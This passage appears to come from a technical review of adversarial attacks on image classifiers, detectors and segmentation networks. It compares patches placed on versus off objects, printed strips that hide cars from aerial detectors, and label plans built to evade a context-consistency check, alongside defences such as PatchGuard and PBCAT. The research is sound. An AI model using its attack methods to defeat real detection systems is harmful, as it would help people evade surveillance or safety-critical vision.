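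Navaratnarajah and colleagues then altered the part of the set either inside or outside the box. They blurred the pixels, added noise, shifted them slightly or changed their values by a constant. They made each change in a single step, computing only its location and not optimizing its pattern. On YOLOv11, changes inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of cases and changes outside it in 3.3%. Successful changes inside the box covered about 3,001 pixels and those outside it about 948, averaged over the four kinds of change.

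The gap between the two positions depended on the attacker's goal. Adding up the successes for all four kinds of change gives:

| Result on YOLOv11 | Successes inside the box | Successes outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Detection removed | 2,946 | 1,252 |
| Category changed | 1,545 | 589 |
| New, false detection added | 2,856 | 2,708 |

Changes outside the object were less than half as successful at removing or relabelling a detection, but almost as successful at producing a false one. This makes sense because a false detection does not have to involve the original object.

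The effect of location also depended on the kind of change. Blurring inside the box removed 1,241 detections, while blurring outside it removed 337. Changing the pixel values by a constant removed nearly as many detections when applied outside the box (254) as inside it (297).

In this test, Navaratnarajah and colleagues altered whatever part of the set lay on each side of the box, and for confident detections most of it lay inside. The smaller area altered outside may simply reflect how little of the set was there, which could also explain part of the lower success rate. They did not fix the number of pixels or search for the fewest that would work, so the test does not show that an attacker needs fewer pixels outside the object. If the 3.3% counts cases where the set lay wholly inside the box as failures, it understates how often outside changes work when they are possible.

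The result for YOLOv11 does not clearly extend to other detectors. On Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR, single-step changes hardly ever removed a detection, whether they were inside or outside the object. According to the paper's text, successful outside changes were also smaller than inside ones on RT-DETR, averaging about 38 pixels against 163, but those averages match its table for Faster R-CNN. In its table for RT-DETR, successful outside changes were larger, averaging about 17 pixels against 4 for inside ones.

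The stronger attacks in *Out-of-the-box* try the part of the set outside the object, the part inside it, and the whole set, then keep the best result. They removed over 30% of YOLOv11's detections with changes that were small by a perceptual measure. Because the best result may include changes inside the object, that figure is not a success rate for attacks confined to the area outside it.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also confined an existing method, Square Attack, to the causal pixels. This reduced the share of pixel values changed from 98.7% to 7.2%, while the attack's success at removing detections fell only from 27.7% to 24.0%. A local perturbation can have most of the effect of one that covers the whole image if it changes the right pixels, some of which may be outside the object.

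### Printed patterns on and around a car

Placing a printed pattern in a real scene adds difficulties that digital tests leave out, such as imprecise placement, changing light and a moving camera. Saha and colleagues mention an early example, a signboard by Huang and colleagues that fools a detector when it stands below a stop sign. The most detailed comparison of positions is of cars seen from above.

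In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained YOLOv3 to find cars in aerial images, then tried to hide cars from it using full knowledge of the detector. One design was a 1,189 × 841 mm patch for the roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3,200 × 200 mm. The strips leave the car untouched, and a driver can park between them. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) therefore recommends the roof patch for moving cars and the surrounding strips for parked ones.

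Du and colleagues optimised both designs to lower the highest objectness score in each training image. They added penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. During training, they varied the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast so that it would still work if printed or placed imperfectly.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part with the same type of detector and added a third design, with strips on the left and right sides only. They measured the average percentage drop in a car's objectness score, which is larger for a stronger attack, and the detector's mean average precision, which is lower for a stronger attack. Mean average precision on clean images was 56.22%.

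| Position | Fall in objectness, computed pattern | Fall in objectness, random pattern | Mean average precision, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% |
| Two sides only | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the strips around the car are the most effective design in digital tests. The strips were the most effective as measured by objectness, but the roof patch lowered the detector's precision slightly more.

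The three strips also cover more area than the roof patch, 1.92 m² against 1.00 m² if all three have the stated size. The two-strip design, at 1.28 m², is closer in area to the roof patch but was weaker on both measures. When Woo and Lee trained the patterns with simulated weather, however, the two side strips reduced objectness more than the roof patch (66.46% against 53.76%), though the roof patch still lowered precision more. The evidence that patterns around the object work better than patterns on it is therefore weak, even in simulation.

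Outdoors, the roof patch lowered the detector's scores more than the strips around the car did. Du and colleagues filmed cars on a side street from the tenth floor of a building and compared the average objectness score with and without each pattern. They tested the strips on two parked cars in sunlight. The strips lowered the average score by 57% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, while the roof patch lowered it by 75% and 71% under the same conditions.

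The result for the white car is weak evidence that the computed pattern had any effect. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, random strips around cars already lowered objectness by 22%, and they report no outdoor test with random strips. The result for the grey car is more convincing. But the roof patch's effect also varied widely by place. On the white car, it lowered the score by 71% on the street and by only 25% in a car park. Two cars and one lighting condition are too few to reliably estimate the difference between positions.

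Woo and Lee's 2026 paper adds no new outdoor evidence. All eleven real-world figures in its table are those of Du and colleagues, whom the table credits, and the number of video frames is the same. Woo and Lee give no outdoor result for the side strips. They suggest that the roof patch holds up better because it moves with the car and stays aligned with it, while small placement errors or changes in viewpoint disturb the relation between the car and the strips. That is plausible, but no experiment varied the placement alone.

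### Do attacks off the object work as often?

The attacks differ in almost every respect that could affect their success, so their headline figures cannot be ranked against one another.

| Attack | Area changed off the object | Visibility | Goal | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | One corner, just under 6% of the image | Obvious patch | Blind the detector to one category | YOLOv2 |
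| *Attack Anything* | Everything except the objects | Obvious pattern | Hide all objects | 19 detectors, including YOLOv5 |
| Navaratnarajah and colleagues, single-step | About 948 pixels in successful removals on YOLOv11 | Often hard to see | Remove, relabel or add a detection | YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR |
| Woo and Lee, digital | About 1.3 or 1.9 m² of ground per car | Obvious strips | Hide cars | YOLOv3 |

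When a single experiment tested both positions, attacks on the object usually hid it better than attacks around it. On YOLOv11, attacks on the object removed more than twice as many detections. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the surrounding strips on both cars. In the simulation with the 3D car, the attack that covered the object hid it more often from most detectors. Attacks on the surroundings did better for some combinations of detector and object, and the three strips did better on one of two digital measures. The two positions were almost equally effective for producing false detections.

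These comparisons changed the perturbation's size as well as its position. The outside parts of Navaratnarajah and colleagues' pixel sets were smaller than the inside parts, which biases the comparison against the surroundings, whereas the strips around the car were larger than the roof patch, which biases it towards them. In *Attack Anything*, the background pattern fills most of the picture, while a pattern on the car can only cover the car. A fair test would optimize a patch of fixed size and shape separately for each position, on and off the object, and attack the same detector each time. It would also have to vary the patch's distance from the object, because a strip beside a car is much closer to the pixels that the detector uses to find the car than a patch in the far corner is, even though both are off the object.

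## Why does a change in one place alter a prediction elsewhere?

A patch in the corner of a photograph can change the label of a stop sign only if the network carries information from the corner to the sign. Vision networks do this through stacked convolutions, attention, and pooling, which averages features over a large area. These connections also help a network recognize objects by their surroundings, so removing them tends to reduce accuracy.

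### Receptive fields that grow with depth

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer below, often 3 × 3 positions. A second such layer combines 3 × 3 of those outputs, so each of its own outputs depends on 5 × 5 pixels. Suppose layer l has a filter kₗ positions wide and moves it sₗ positions at a time. After L layers, the receptive field has width

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁),

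where the product is 1 for the first layer. Five 3 × 3 layers that move one position at a time give a width of 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 pixels. If each layer moves two positions at a time, the width is 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 63 pixels. For ResNet-50, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give a width of 483 pixels. Its usual input is only 224 pixels wide, so every position in its last feature map can depend on every pixel of the image.

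This theoretical receptive field includes pixels whose influence is tiny. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that a central pixel affects the output through many paths and a pixel near the edge through very few. In a one-dimensional network of ten layers with filters two positions wide, 252 paths lead to the output from the middle pixel and only one from each end. In their simplified model, the influence follows a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number itself. Deeper networks therefore use a smaller fraction of their theoretical field.

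Luo and colleagues call the area with real influence the effective receptive field, though *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses that term for the theoretical receptive field. They measured it in a ResNet that labels street scenes. The theoretical field was 505 × 505 pixels, but the effective one was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after, or roughly 7% of the theoretical area.

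Only the theoretical receptive field strictly limits where an attack can come from, so an attacker can also make changes outside the effective field. Luo and colleagues measured how the output responds to small changes, and that response depends on the input. An attacker can make large changes and search for the pattern that the network amplifies most.

### Pooling lets a few positions decide the label

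Many classifiers average their last feature map over all positions and compute the class scores from the average. Because both steps are linear, computing class scores at each position and averaging them gives the same result. A few positions with large enough scores can therefore outweigh all the others.

Suppose a feature map has 49 cells. The true class scores 10 in 20 of them and zero elsewhere, so its mean is 200/49 = 4.08. A false class starts at zero everywhere. To overtake the true class, it needs more than 200 from a single cell, or more than 50 from each of four cells. Ordinary averaging doesn't limit these scores. If the network caps every cell at 10, four cells can raise the false class's mean to only 40/49 = 0.82, and the attack fails. Even if those four cells had supported the true class and the attacker also sets their true-class scores to zero, the true class keeps a mean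 of 160/49 = 3.27 and the attack still fails.

The cap protects the label only if the attacker controls few cells. If the attacker controls 21 cells, the false class wins, and 11 are enough if all of them had supported the true class. In ResNet-50, a single patch lies within the theoretical receptive field of all 49 cells.

Xiang and colleagues found signs of both weaknesses when they attacked ResNet-50 with a patch covering 3% of the image. On ImageNet, the share of positions that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final label was wrong for 99.9% of images. The patches also produced extremely large scores for the false class. Their attacker can place the patch on the object, so these figures show how far a patch's influence spreads but not how well a patch works from outside the object.

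### Attention has no built-in distance limit

A vision transformer turns each tile of the image into a list of numbers called a token. From every token it computes a query, a key and a value, and then updates all tokens at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key, and the softmax turns each row of results into weights that sum to 1. Each token then receives a weighted average of all the values, and the formula does not reduce the weights of distant tiles.

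One tile can therefore dominate all the others. With 196 tiles and equal comparison scores, each tile receives a weight of about 0.5%. If an attacker raises one key's score by 10 for every query, that tile's weight becomes e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 195), or about 99%. Lovisotto and colleagues, whose attention-drawing patch appeared earlier, explain that a single key can score highly with all queries because the queries in trained transformers tend to form one cluster and the keys another, so moving one key towards the queries brings it closer to most of them.

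Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Under the same standard attack, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 49.0% for the convolutional network ResNet-50, from 82.0% to 16.8% for the transformer DeiT-B, and from 85.0% to 3.1% for ViT-B, also a transformer. Adding a term that draws attention to the patch lowered accuracy further, to 13.1% for DeiT-B and 0.1% for ViT-B. The researchers caution that a patch in the centre might have hurt ResNet-50 more, which would fit the weak influence of pixels at the edge of a receptive field.

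They also attacked DETR, a detector that feeds convolutional features into a transformer, on 100 MS COCO images. A corner patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced the mean average precision of the larger version from 54.41 to 2.07, and that of a smaller version from 53.00 to 21.03. These scores leave out boxes that the patch mostly covered, so the patch also disrupted detection elsewhere in the image. An attack that did not use the detector's output and only misdirected attention in the first transformer layer reduced the larger version's score to 2.05. This is direct evidence that attention can carry the effect of a distant patch.

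### Indirect attacks on segmentation networks

Semantic segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, so researchers can use it to measure how far an attack reaches. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) altered only static parts of street scenes, such as roads and buildings, to try to make the network relabel moving objects, such as cars, as the nearest background. The pixels they could change never overlapped with the pixels whose labels they wanted to change. The loss also penalized changes to all other labels, which stayed the same more than 98% of the time.

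The comparison covers five networks. FCN is a plain convolutional network. DRN widens its receptive field by spacing out the positions its filters read. PSPNet pools features over regions of several sizes, PSANet connects every position to every other, and DANet uses attention. All except DRN share the same type of ResNet backbone, so differences between those four come mainly from how they add context.

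The next table gives each network's accuracy on clean images, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions (mIoU), and the share of targeted pixels that took the label the attacker wanted. The attacks used 150 images from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, at 1,024 × 512 pixels. Faint noise could change pixel values by up to 1% of their range, while the distance tests allowed changes of up to half the range. The last column shows results for attacks limited to the 5% of static pixels where they were most effective.

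| Network | Clean mIoU | Faint noise, all static areas | At least 50 pixels away | At least 100 pixels away | At least 150 pixels away | Best 5% of static pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 56% | 22% | 3% | 1% | 4.5% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 79% | 81% | 43% | 10% | 21% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 85% | 73% | 60% | 23% | 21% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 85% | 71% | 65% | 47% | 44% |

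Changes at least 100 pixels from any moving object had no effect on FCN but relabelled 43–65% of the targeted pixels in PSPNet, PSANet and DANet. The result for FCN fits the limited effective field that Luo and colleagues measured in a similar network. Some of the decline with distance may occur simply because an attacker who must keep further away has fewer static pixels to change, but that cannot explain the gap between networks at the same distance.

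To find the best 5%, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static area into rectangles and added a penalty for each rectangle that the noise used:

λ₂ Σₜ ‖Mₜ⊙δ‖₂.

Mₜ is the mask for rectangle t, and λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the noise in most rectangles to zero. The procedure then kept the rectangles with the strongest noise and optimized again inside those alone. On PASCAL VOC, the same procedure relabelled 69% of the targeted pixels for PSANet and 12% for FCN.

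Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks because they use more context. Their figures support the link to context better than the link to accuracy. DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN but more sensitive, and DANet was only 0.01 more accurate than FCN but far more sensitive. How a network uses context also matters. PSPNet was the most accurate of the five, yet PSANet, which connects all positions directly, was easier to attack from 150 pixels away.

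Their results for universal patches are less consistent. They placed one patch in the centre of every image, where it could cover objects, and counted all pixels whose label changed. A patch covering 2.3% of a Cityscapes image changed 60% of labels for PSANet, but only 11% for PSPNet, 10% for DANet and 4% for FCN. On PASCAL VOC, patches of 1% and 2.3% affected FCN about as much as PSANet, and PSANet was clearly more vulnerable only at 4% and above.

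They also built a detector for these attacks. It measures how far the features at each position are from the typical features of each class. For the two attacks on static regions, it scored 0.82–0.94 at picking out the affected pixels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the attacks in that test was designed to evade the detector.

### Are transformers more exposed?

Transformers draw on wider context than convolutional networks, but recent results are mixed on whether this makes them easier to attack from a distance. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) put a patch covering about 2% of the image in the centre of Cityscapes photographs. They conclude that its effects stay local in convolutional networks but not in the transformer SegFormer. SegFormer's mIoU fell from 0.81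 with a random patch to 0.45 with one computed for it, while five convolutional networks lost between 0.04 and 0.13. But a sixth convolutional network, BiSeNetV2, fell from 0.68 to 0.30, slightly more than SegFormer. The scores also cover the whole image, so they do not show how far from the patch the errors occurred.

Patches trained on one of these models had almost no effect on the others. *OmniPatch* (2026) reports a single patch that works on both transformer and convolutional segmentation models, so this failure to transfer is not universal.

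For classifiers, some recent evidence favours transformers. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested ten ImageNet models with patches and added noise, and found ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny markedly more resilient than convolutional networks, though the patches were not designed to exploit attention. Training data matters too. In *Vision Transformers*, the lowest attack success rate was 40.04%, for a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, compared with 66.40% for its counterpart pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

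Spreading attention widely may even make a transformer more robust. An unrelated paper also called *PatchGuard* (2025) argues that a transformer is easier to attack when each token draws on only a few others, because those few then have a large effect. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that smoothing the attention weights so that no single tile could dominate made the model more robust to patches and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images. Much like the cap in the pooling example, smoothing can keep one region from controlling the result while the network still combines information from the whole image.

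Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each token attends to a few sampled positions instead of all of them. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), this breaks the assumption behind attacks that direct every token's attention to one patch. Attackers have adapted by using one patch to redirect the sampling towards a second patch. *Corrupting Attention* disrupts attention with faint noise instead of a patch.

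### Limiting what a patch can reach

Xiang and colleagues accept less context in return for a guarantee. Where Saha and colleagues' training only discourages a detector from using context, their PatchGuard classifier uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with many 3 × 3 filters reduced to 1 × 1, so that each position depends on just 17 × 17 pixels. If a patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide and neighbouring positions s pixels apart, the patch can affect a window of at most

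w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

positions in each direction. For a patch covering 1% of a 224-pixel image, p is about 23. BagNet's 26 × 26 positions are about 8 pixels apart, so w is 5 and the patch reaches at most 25 of 676 positions.

An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, caps the score at each position, as in the pooling example. PatchGuard instead finds the window with the most evidence for each class, deletes it and adds up the rest. This removes any large scores an attacker creates for a false class, and small scores are too weak to change the label. The true class also loses its strongest window, but clean images usually contain enough other evidence for it.

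Xiang and colleagues could then prove, for individual images, that no single square patch of a given size, wherever it is placed, can change a correct label. The table below compares accuracy on clean images with the share of images that have this guarantee. ImageNette is an easier set with ten classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, guaranteed (1% / 3% patch) | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, guaranteed (1% / 3% patch) |
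|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | none | 99.6% | none |
| BagNet | 56.5% | none | 95.9% | none |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% / 3.1% | 94.9% | 74.6% / 45.9% |
| PatchGuard | 55.1% | 32.3% / 19.7% | 95.2% | 89.0% / 83.0% |

PatchGuard lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points. The small receptive field causes nearly all of that loss, and deleting evidence causes little. PatchGuard's advantage over Clipped BagNet comes partly from its training, which also used the proof method. Shrinking the receptive field further, to 9 × 9 pixels, lowered both clean and guaranteed accuracy on ImageNette.

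These results support the link between context and exposure, but a guarantee does not require such a narrow field. *CertMask* (2025), a masking defence, provides guarantees for several models, including the transformer ViT-B/16. *MRCert* (2026) notes that vision transformers perform best in many defences of this kind.

### Training on patches and faint noise together

Adversarial training keeps the receptive field the same but aims to make the network respond less to adversarial perturbations. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Faster R-CNN in *PBCAT*. During training, each object had a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random place inside its bounding box. They divided the patch into 64 squares and kept the half with the largest gradients, where changes should affect the loss most. They also added noise of at most 4/255 to every pixel in the image.

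They tested the detector on people, using an adversarial patch and two kinds of adversarial clothing, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The attacker had full knowledge of each defended model. The scores are average precision, where a detection counts if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5:

| Training | Clean photographs | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
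| Faint whole-image noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lost less than one point on clean photographs of people. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of clean accuracy but give no clean score for the 80 MS COCO categories on which they trained the detector. The whole-image noise was essential, since training with local patches alone gave scores of 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8 under the three attacks, hardly different from ordinary training.

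PBCAT also helped DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, raising its score from 2.4 to 56.3 under the patch attack and from 2.8 to 56.8 under AdvCaT, but only from 0.3 to 16.8 under AdvTexture. A detector can therefore become much harder to fool without losing any access to context, at least when the attack lies on the object. The training patches all lay inside the objects' boxes, and the test attacks covered the objects or the people's clothes. Detectors trained with PBCAT remain untested against a patch in the corner of the image.

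## How is an attack built that changes the scene along with the target?

An attacker can make a detector mislabel an object's neighbours as well as the object, so that the scene seems to support the false label. For example, a crosswalk may pass for a boat more easily if the detector reports water where the stop sign stands. Relabelling the neighbours could make the false label easier to impose, and it could also get the image past a defence that compares the labels with one another. The evidence for the second benefit is much stronger.

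### From context graphs to an attack plan

Cai and colleagues' 2021 attack stores its co-occurrence, distance and size statistics in three graphs. In each graph, the nodes are object categories and the edges hold the statistics.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to report a table. Chairs often appear with tables, so "chair" is a good label for a helper object. If the photograph contains another object, the attack can relabel it as a chair. If the attack has to insert one into the background, the distance and size graphs supply a plausible position and size. The resulting attack plan lists a category, a box and a confidence score for each object.

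The attack then runs I-FGSM over the whole image to find noise that makes a detector report this plan. Because the attacker cannot see inside the victim detector, the attack computes the noise on two stand-in detectors, called surrogates, together. These are Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

The first plan contains no helper objects. If the victim does not report the wanted label for the target object, the attacker adds a helper to the plan, computes new noise and tries again, with up to six queries in all. The attacker uses the victim's answers only to decide when to stop, not to compute the noise. The UC Riverside research group's own summary (2022) puts the number of queries at five or fewer. The two counts are compatible if the smaller one leaves out the final query, whose answer can no longer change what the attacker does.

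### One scene from start to finish

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* uses a version of this sequential attack as a baseline and shows its effect on a photograph of a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person. The attacker wanted the dog labeled as a boat, and computed the noise on Faster R-CNN, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The victim system used a different detector, RetinaNet, and rejected any image in which two of the detected labels had never appeared together in the training photographs.

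The first plan changed the dog's label to boat and left the other three objects alone. After this failed, the attack added one more object to the plan at each attempt, drawing its new label at random from the categories that co-occur with boats. The second and third attempts also failed. In the fourth plan, the dog, the sofa, the cat and the person were all to be labeled as boats.

RetinaNet labeled the dog and the sofa as boats and did not report the cat or the person. This counted as a success because the dog received the intended label and the remaining labels did not conflict. Half of the plan had failed, but the check could not detect that two objects were missing.

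### How much do the helpers contribute?

Cai and colleagues compared three conditions. One relabelled the target object alone, another added helpers with random labels, and the third added helpers that fit the false label. Only the target object's label counted towards success. On PASCAL VOC with a per-pixel limit of 10, the fooling rates were:

| Objects relabelled | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | DETR (not used to compute the noise) |
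|---|---|---|
| Target only | 40.0% | 9.6% |
| Target and helpers with random labels | 52.4% | 17.4% |
| Target and helpers that fit | 55.8% | 20.2% |

Random labels for the helper objects produced about three quarters of the gain over the target-only attack. Choosing labels that fit added another 3.4 points on Faster R-CNN and 2.8 on DETR, the transformer-based detector. This added benefit is small but fairly consistent. Across eight detectors, three noise limits and two datasets, random labels did better in only two of 48 comparisons, both on MS COCO.

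The larger gain, from no helpers to random ones, is harder to interpret because the two attacks had different numbers of attempts. The attack with random helpers was also sequential, and it started from a plan with no helpers, which is the target-only attack. The target-only attack stopped there, so the attack with random helpers could hardly do worse. Cai and colleagues don't report a run that gave the target-only attack as many attempts.

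The number of attempts alone could account for the whole gain from random helpers. If each attempt on DETR had an independent 9.6% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed in 1 − 0.904⁶ = 45% of cases, far more than the 17.4% measured with random helpers. The 45% is not a realistic prediction, because attempts on the same photograph are not independent and every attempt fails on some photographs. A fair baseline would also give the target-only attack six attempts, each from a different random starting point so that it did not produce the same noise six times.

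On the surrogate detectors, helpers can only improve the search for noise that was already permitted without them. All three conditions allowed the same changes to the same pixels, and success depended only on the target object. If helpers raise the success rate on Faster R-CNN, the target-only search must have missed noise that would have worked.

The search may have missed it because of the plan itself. Such a plan usually requires the detector to keep the true labels of all other objects, some of which share features with the target. Changing the target's label while preserving theirs can then require conflicting changes to the noise. The zero-query researchers observed this kind of conflict when an object overlapped the target or lay very close to it. Pushing the two towards different labels lowered the success rate, so they gave every object that overlapped the target by at least 0.3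 the same new label.

Random helpers may also work by removing evidence for the true label. Replacing a chair with a bus removes a sign that the scene is a living room, even though it doesn't suggest that the object beside it is a table. If nothing checks the other labels, an absurd scene doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed.

All three conditions used whole-image noise, so the comparison concerns label extent alone.

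### A check on pairs of labels

The zero-query study adds a context consistency check to the victim system. During training, the defender counts how often each pair of categories appears in the same photograph and stores the counts in a matrix G. The check accepts a list of detected labels L only if

G(i, j) > η for every pair of different labels i and j in L.

In the basic version, η is 0, so a pair of labels is acceptable if the two appear together in at least one training photograph. A higher η also rejects rare pairs. In graph terms, the detected labels must form a fully connected group.

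Under this rule, relabelling every object at random creates more pairs of labels that can fail the check. Suppose a photograph contains k objects with different labels, all of which have appeared together before. If the attacker relabels only the target object, only the k − 1 pairs that include the new label can fail, whereas giving every object a random label means that all k(k − 1)/2 pairs are new and can fail.

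Suppose any two categories have an independent 80% chance of having appeared together. With three objects, a target-only plan passes with probability 0.8² = 64% and a random plan with probability 0.8³ = 51%. With five objects, the probabilities are 0.8⁴ = 41% and 0.8¹⁰ = 11%. These calculations assume that every change in the plan succeeds.

For example, in a photograph of two chairs and a dining table, the attacker wanted one chair reported as a dog. A random plan made RetinaNet report a dog, a bus and a bird, but the check detected the attack because those labels did not fit together. A consistent plan made RetinaNet report two dogs and a person, and the attack passed the check.

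### One attempt, with every label chosen in advance

An attacker who queries the victim model repeatedly may draw attention. In the zero-query attack, the attacker therefore sends one image and gets no answer, so they have to choose the labels for the whole scene in advance.

It begins with the set T of labels that co-occur with the wanted label. For each object other than the target, it then picks a label from T. The simpler version picks at random. The full version consults a table of perturbation success probabilities, whose entry M(a, b) is the estimated chance that noise can turn an object with label a into one with label b. For an object labelled a, the attack chooses

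b* = arg max M(a, b), over all labels b in T.

The attacker measures these probabilities beforehand on training photographs. This takes a lot of computation because the table has one entry for every pair of labels, or 400 for PASCAL VOC and 6,400 for MS COCO, and each combination of surrogate, noise limit and attack method needs its own table. Because the table is measured on the surrogate, it only approximates the probabilities for an unknown victim.

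The researchers mention that the plan could be chosen to maximize each probability separately, their average, or the smallest of them. They used the first option for simplicity. If each object's label can be chosen freely from T, the same plan is best under all three rules, since taking the best label for every object also gives the highest average and the highest minimum. The rules would differ if choosing one helper's label restricted the choices for the others.

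Strictly, the algorithm should also compare the helper labels with each other, but as published it compares each one only with the wanted label. Two helpers that both co-occur with "person" may never have appeared together, in which case the check would reject the image. The algorithm therefore does not fully guarantee the consistency claimed for the method.

Once the plan is fixed, the attack runs PGD over the whole image for up to 50 steps of size 2. The experiments used 500 VOC photographs with two to six objects each. The detectors were published between 2015 and 2020 and trained on MS COCO. The researchers kept only the labels that also exist in VOC.

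Here, an attack counts towards the fooling rate only if the target object takes the wanted label and all the detected labels pass the check. This definition is stricter than the one in Cai and colleagues' experiment. The next table gives the rates in per cent for noise computed on Faster R-CNN.

| Attack plan | Faster R-CNN, limit 50 | RetinaNet, limit 50 | Libra R-CNN, limit 50 | FoveaBox, limit 50 | Faster R-CNN, limit 10 | Other three, limit 10 |
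|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 34.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 25.4 | 30.4 | 13.8–17.8 |
| Target object only | 60.0 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 34.8 | 48.2 | 14.0–20.2 |
| Consistent labels, picked at random | 90.0 | 46.6 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 65.2 | 21.0–24.2 |
| Consistent labels, picked by success probability | 92.6 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 56.8 | 70.6 | 23.2–28.2 |
| Sequential attack, up to six attempts | 95.0 | 61.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 35.8–46.2 |

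The paper calls the target-only attack "Few-Query 0" because it is the first step of the sequential attack. The first four rows all describe single attempts, so the number of attempts cannot explain the gaps between them.

With full knowledge of the detector, random relabelling did much worse than relabelling the target object alone. Its result rose only from 30.4% at a noise limit of 10 to 34.0% at a limit of 50, while the consistent plans gained more than 20 points. This would be expected if the check was the main obstacle. Stronger noise makes the target object more likely to take the wanted label, but it also makes the random labels around it more likely to appear, and those let the check detect the attack.

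Cai and colleagues found the opposite order for two reasons. First, they ran no check, so a random label could not hurt the attack once it appeared. Second, their attack tried the target object alone and added random helpers only after that failed, whereas the random plan in the zero-query study relabelled everything at once in a single attempt.

In this table, the disadvantage of random labels mostly disappears on black-box detectors. At a limit of 50, random and target-only plans performed almost equally on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN, and random labels were clearly worse only on FoveaBox. This is possibly because noise computed on another detector often fails to impose the random labels, so the original labels remain and fewer conflicts arise. With Libra R-CNN as the surrogate, however, random plans did worse than target-only plans on all three other detectors, with 18.2–26.2% against 25.8–35.6%.

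Consistent plans helped in both settings, but at a perturbation limit of 10 they still failed on black-box detectors in more than 70% of cases. The success rates above 90% came from tests where the attacker knew the detector fully and the limit was 50, which allows fairly strong noise, about a fifth of the full range of a pixel value.

The gain from the success table is less certain than the gain from consistency. On Faster R-CNN, the table added 2.6 points (13 of 500 photographs) at a limit of 50 and nothing at a limit of 40. On Libra R-CNN, it added 9.4 points at a limit of 50 but only 0.4 points at 40.

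At a limit of 50, a single attempt with the full attack beat five attempts with the sequential attack on Faster R-CNN, three on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN, and two on FoveaBox. At a limit of 10, it beat three sequential attempts on Faster R-CNN and two on the other detectors. Six sequential attempts beat the full attack on every detector at both limits.

### How strict is the check?

The benefit of consistent labels depends on how many pairs of labels the check rejects. The differences between the plans were smaller on MS COCO. On Faster R-CNN at a limit of 50, the rates were 55.2% for random labels, 71.4% for the target object alone, and 82.2% and 85.0% for the two consistent plans. On RetinaNet at a limit of 10, random labels and the simpler consistent plan both had a rate of 14.2%.

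This may be because COCO photographs usually show more categories at once than VOC photographs do, which gives an unlikely pair more chances to appear together. Once a pair has appeared together in one photograph, a check with η = 0 always accepts it.

The fooling rate counts an attack as successful only if it changes the target's label and escapes detection, so it does not show how much the helpers contribute to changing the label. On Faster R-CNN at a limit of 50, 40% of target-only attacks failed. Some may have failed to change the label, and others may have changed it and been caught. Reporting these failures separately would have shown whether consistent neighbours make the target easier to relabel or only make the attack harder to notice.

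Noise can also make objects vanish from the victim's detections. In one photograph, the attacker wanted a sofa reported as a bicycle. The sequential attack also aimed to change a chair into a bicycle, and the victim failed to detect the sofa. The zero-query attack aimed to change the chair into a person and left the television alone, and the victim reported the sofa as a bicycle. In the photograph with the dog, the zero-query attack failed. It left the person alone and turned the sofa into a boat, while the dog and the cat both vanished. The researchers saw this more often at lower noise limits. As long as the target object is still detected, the loss of other objects can only help an attack pass the pairwise check.

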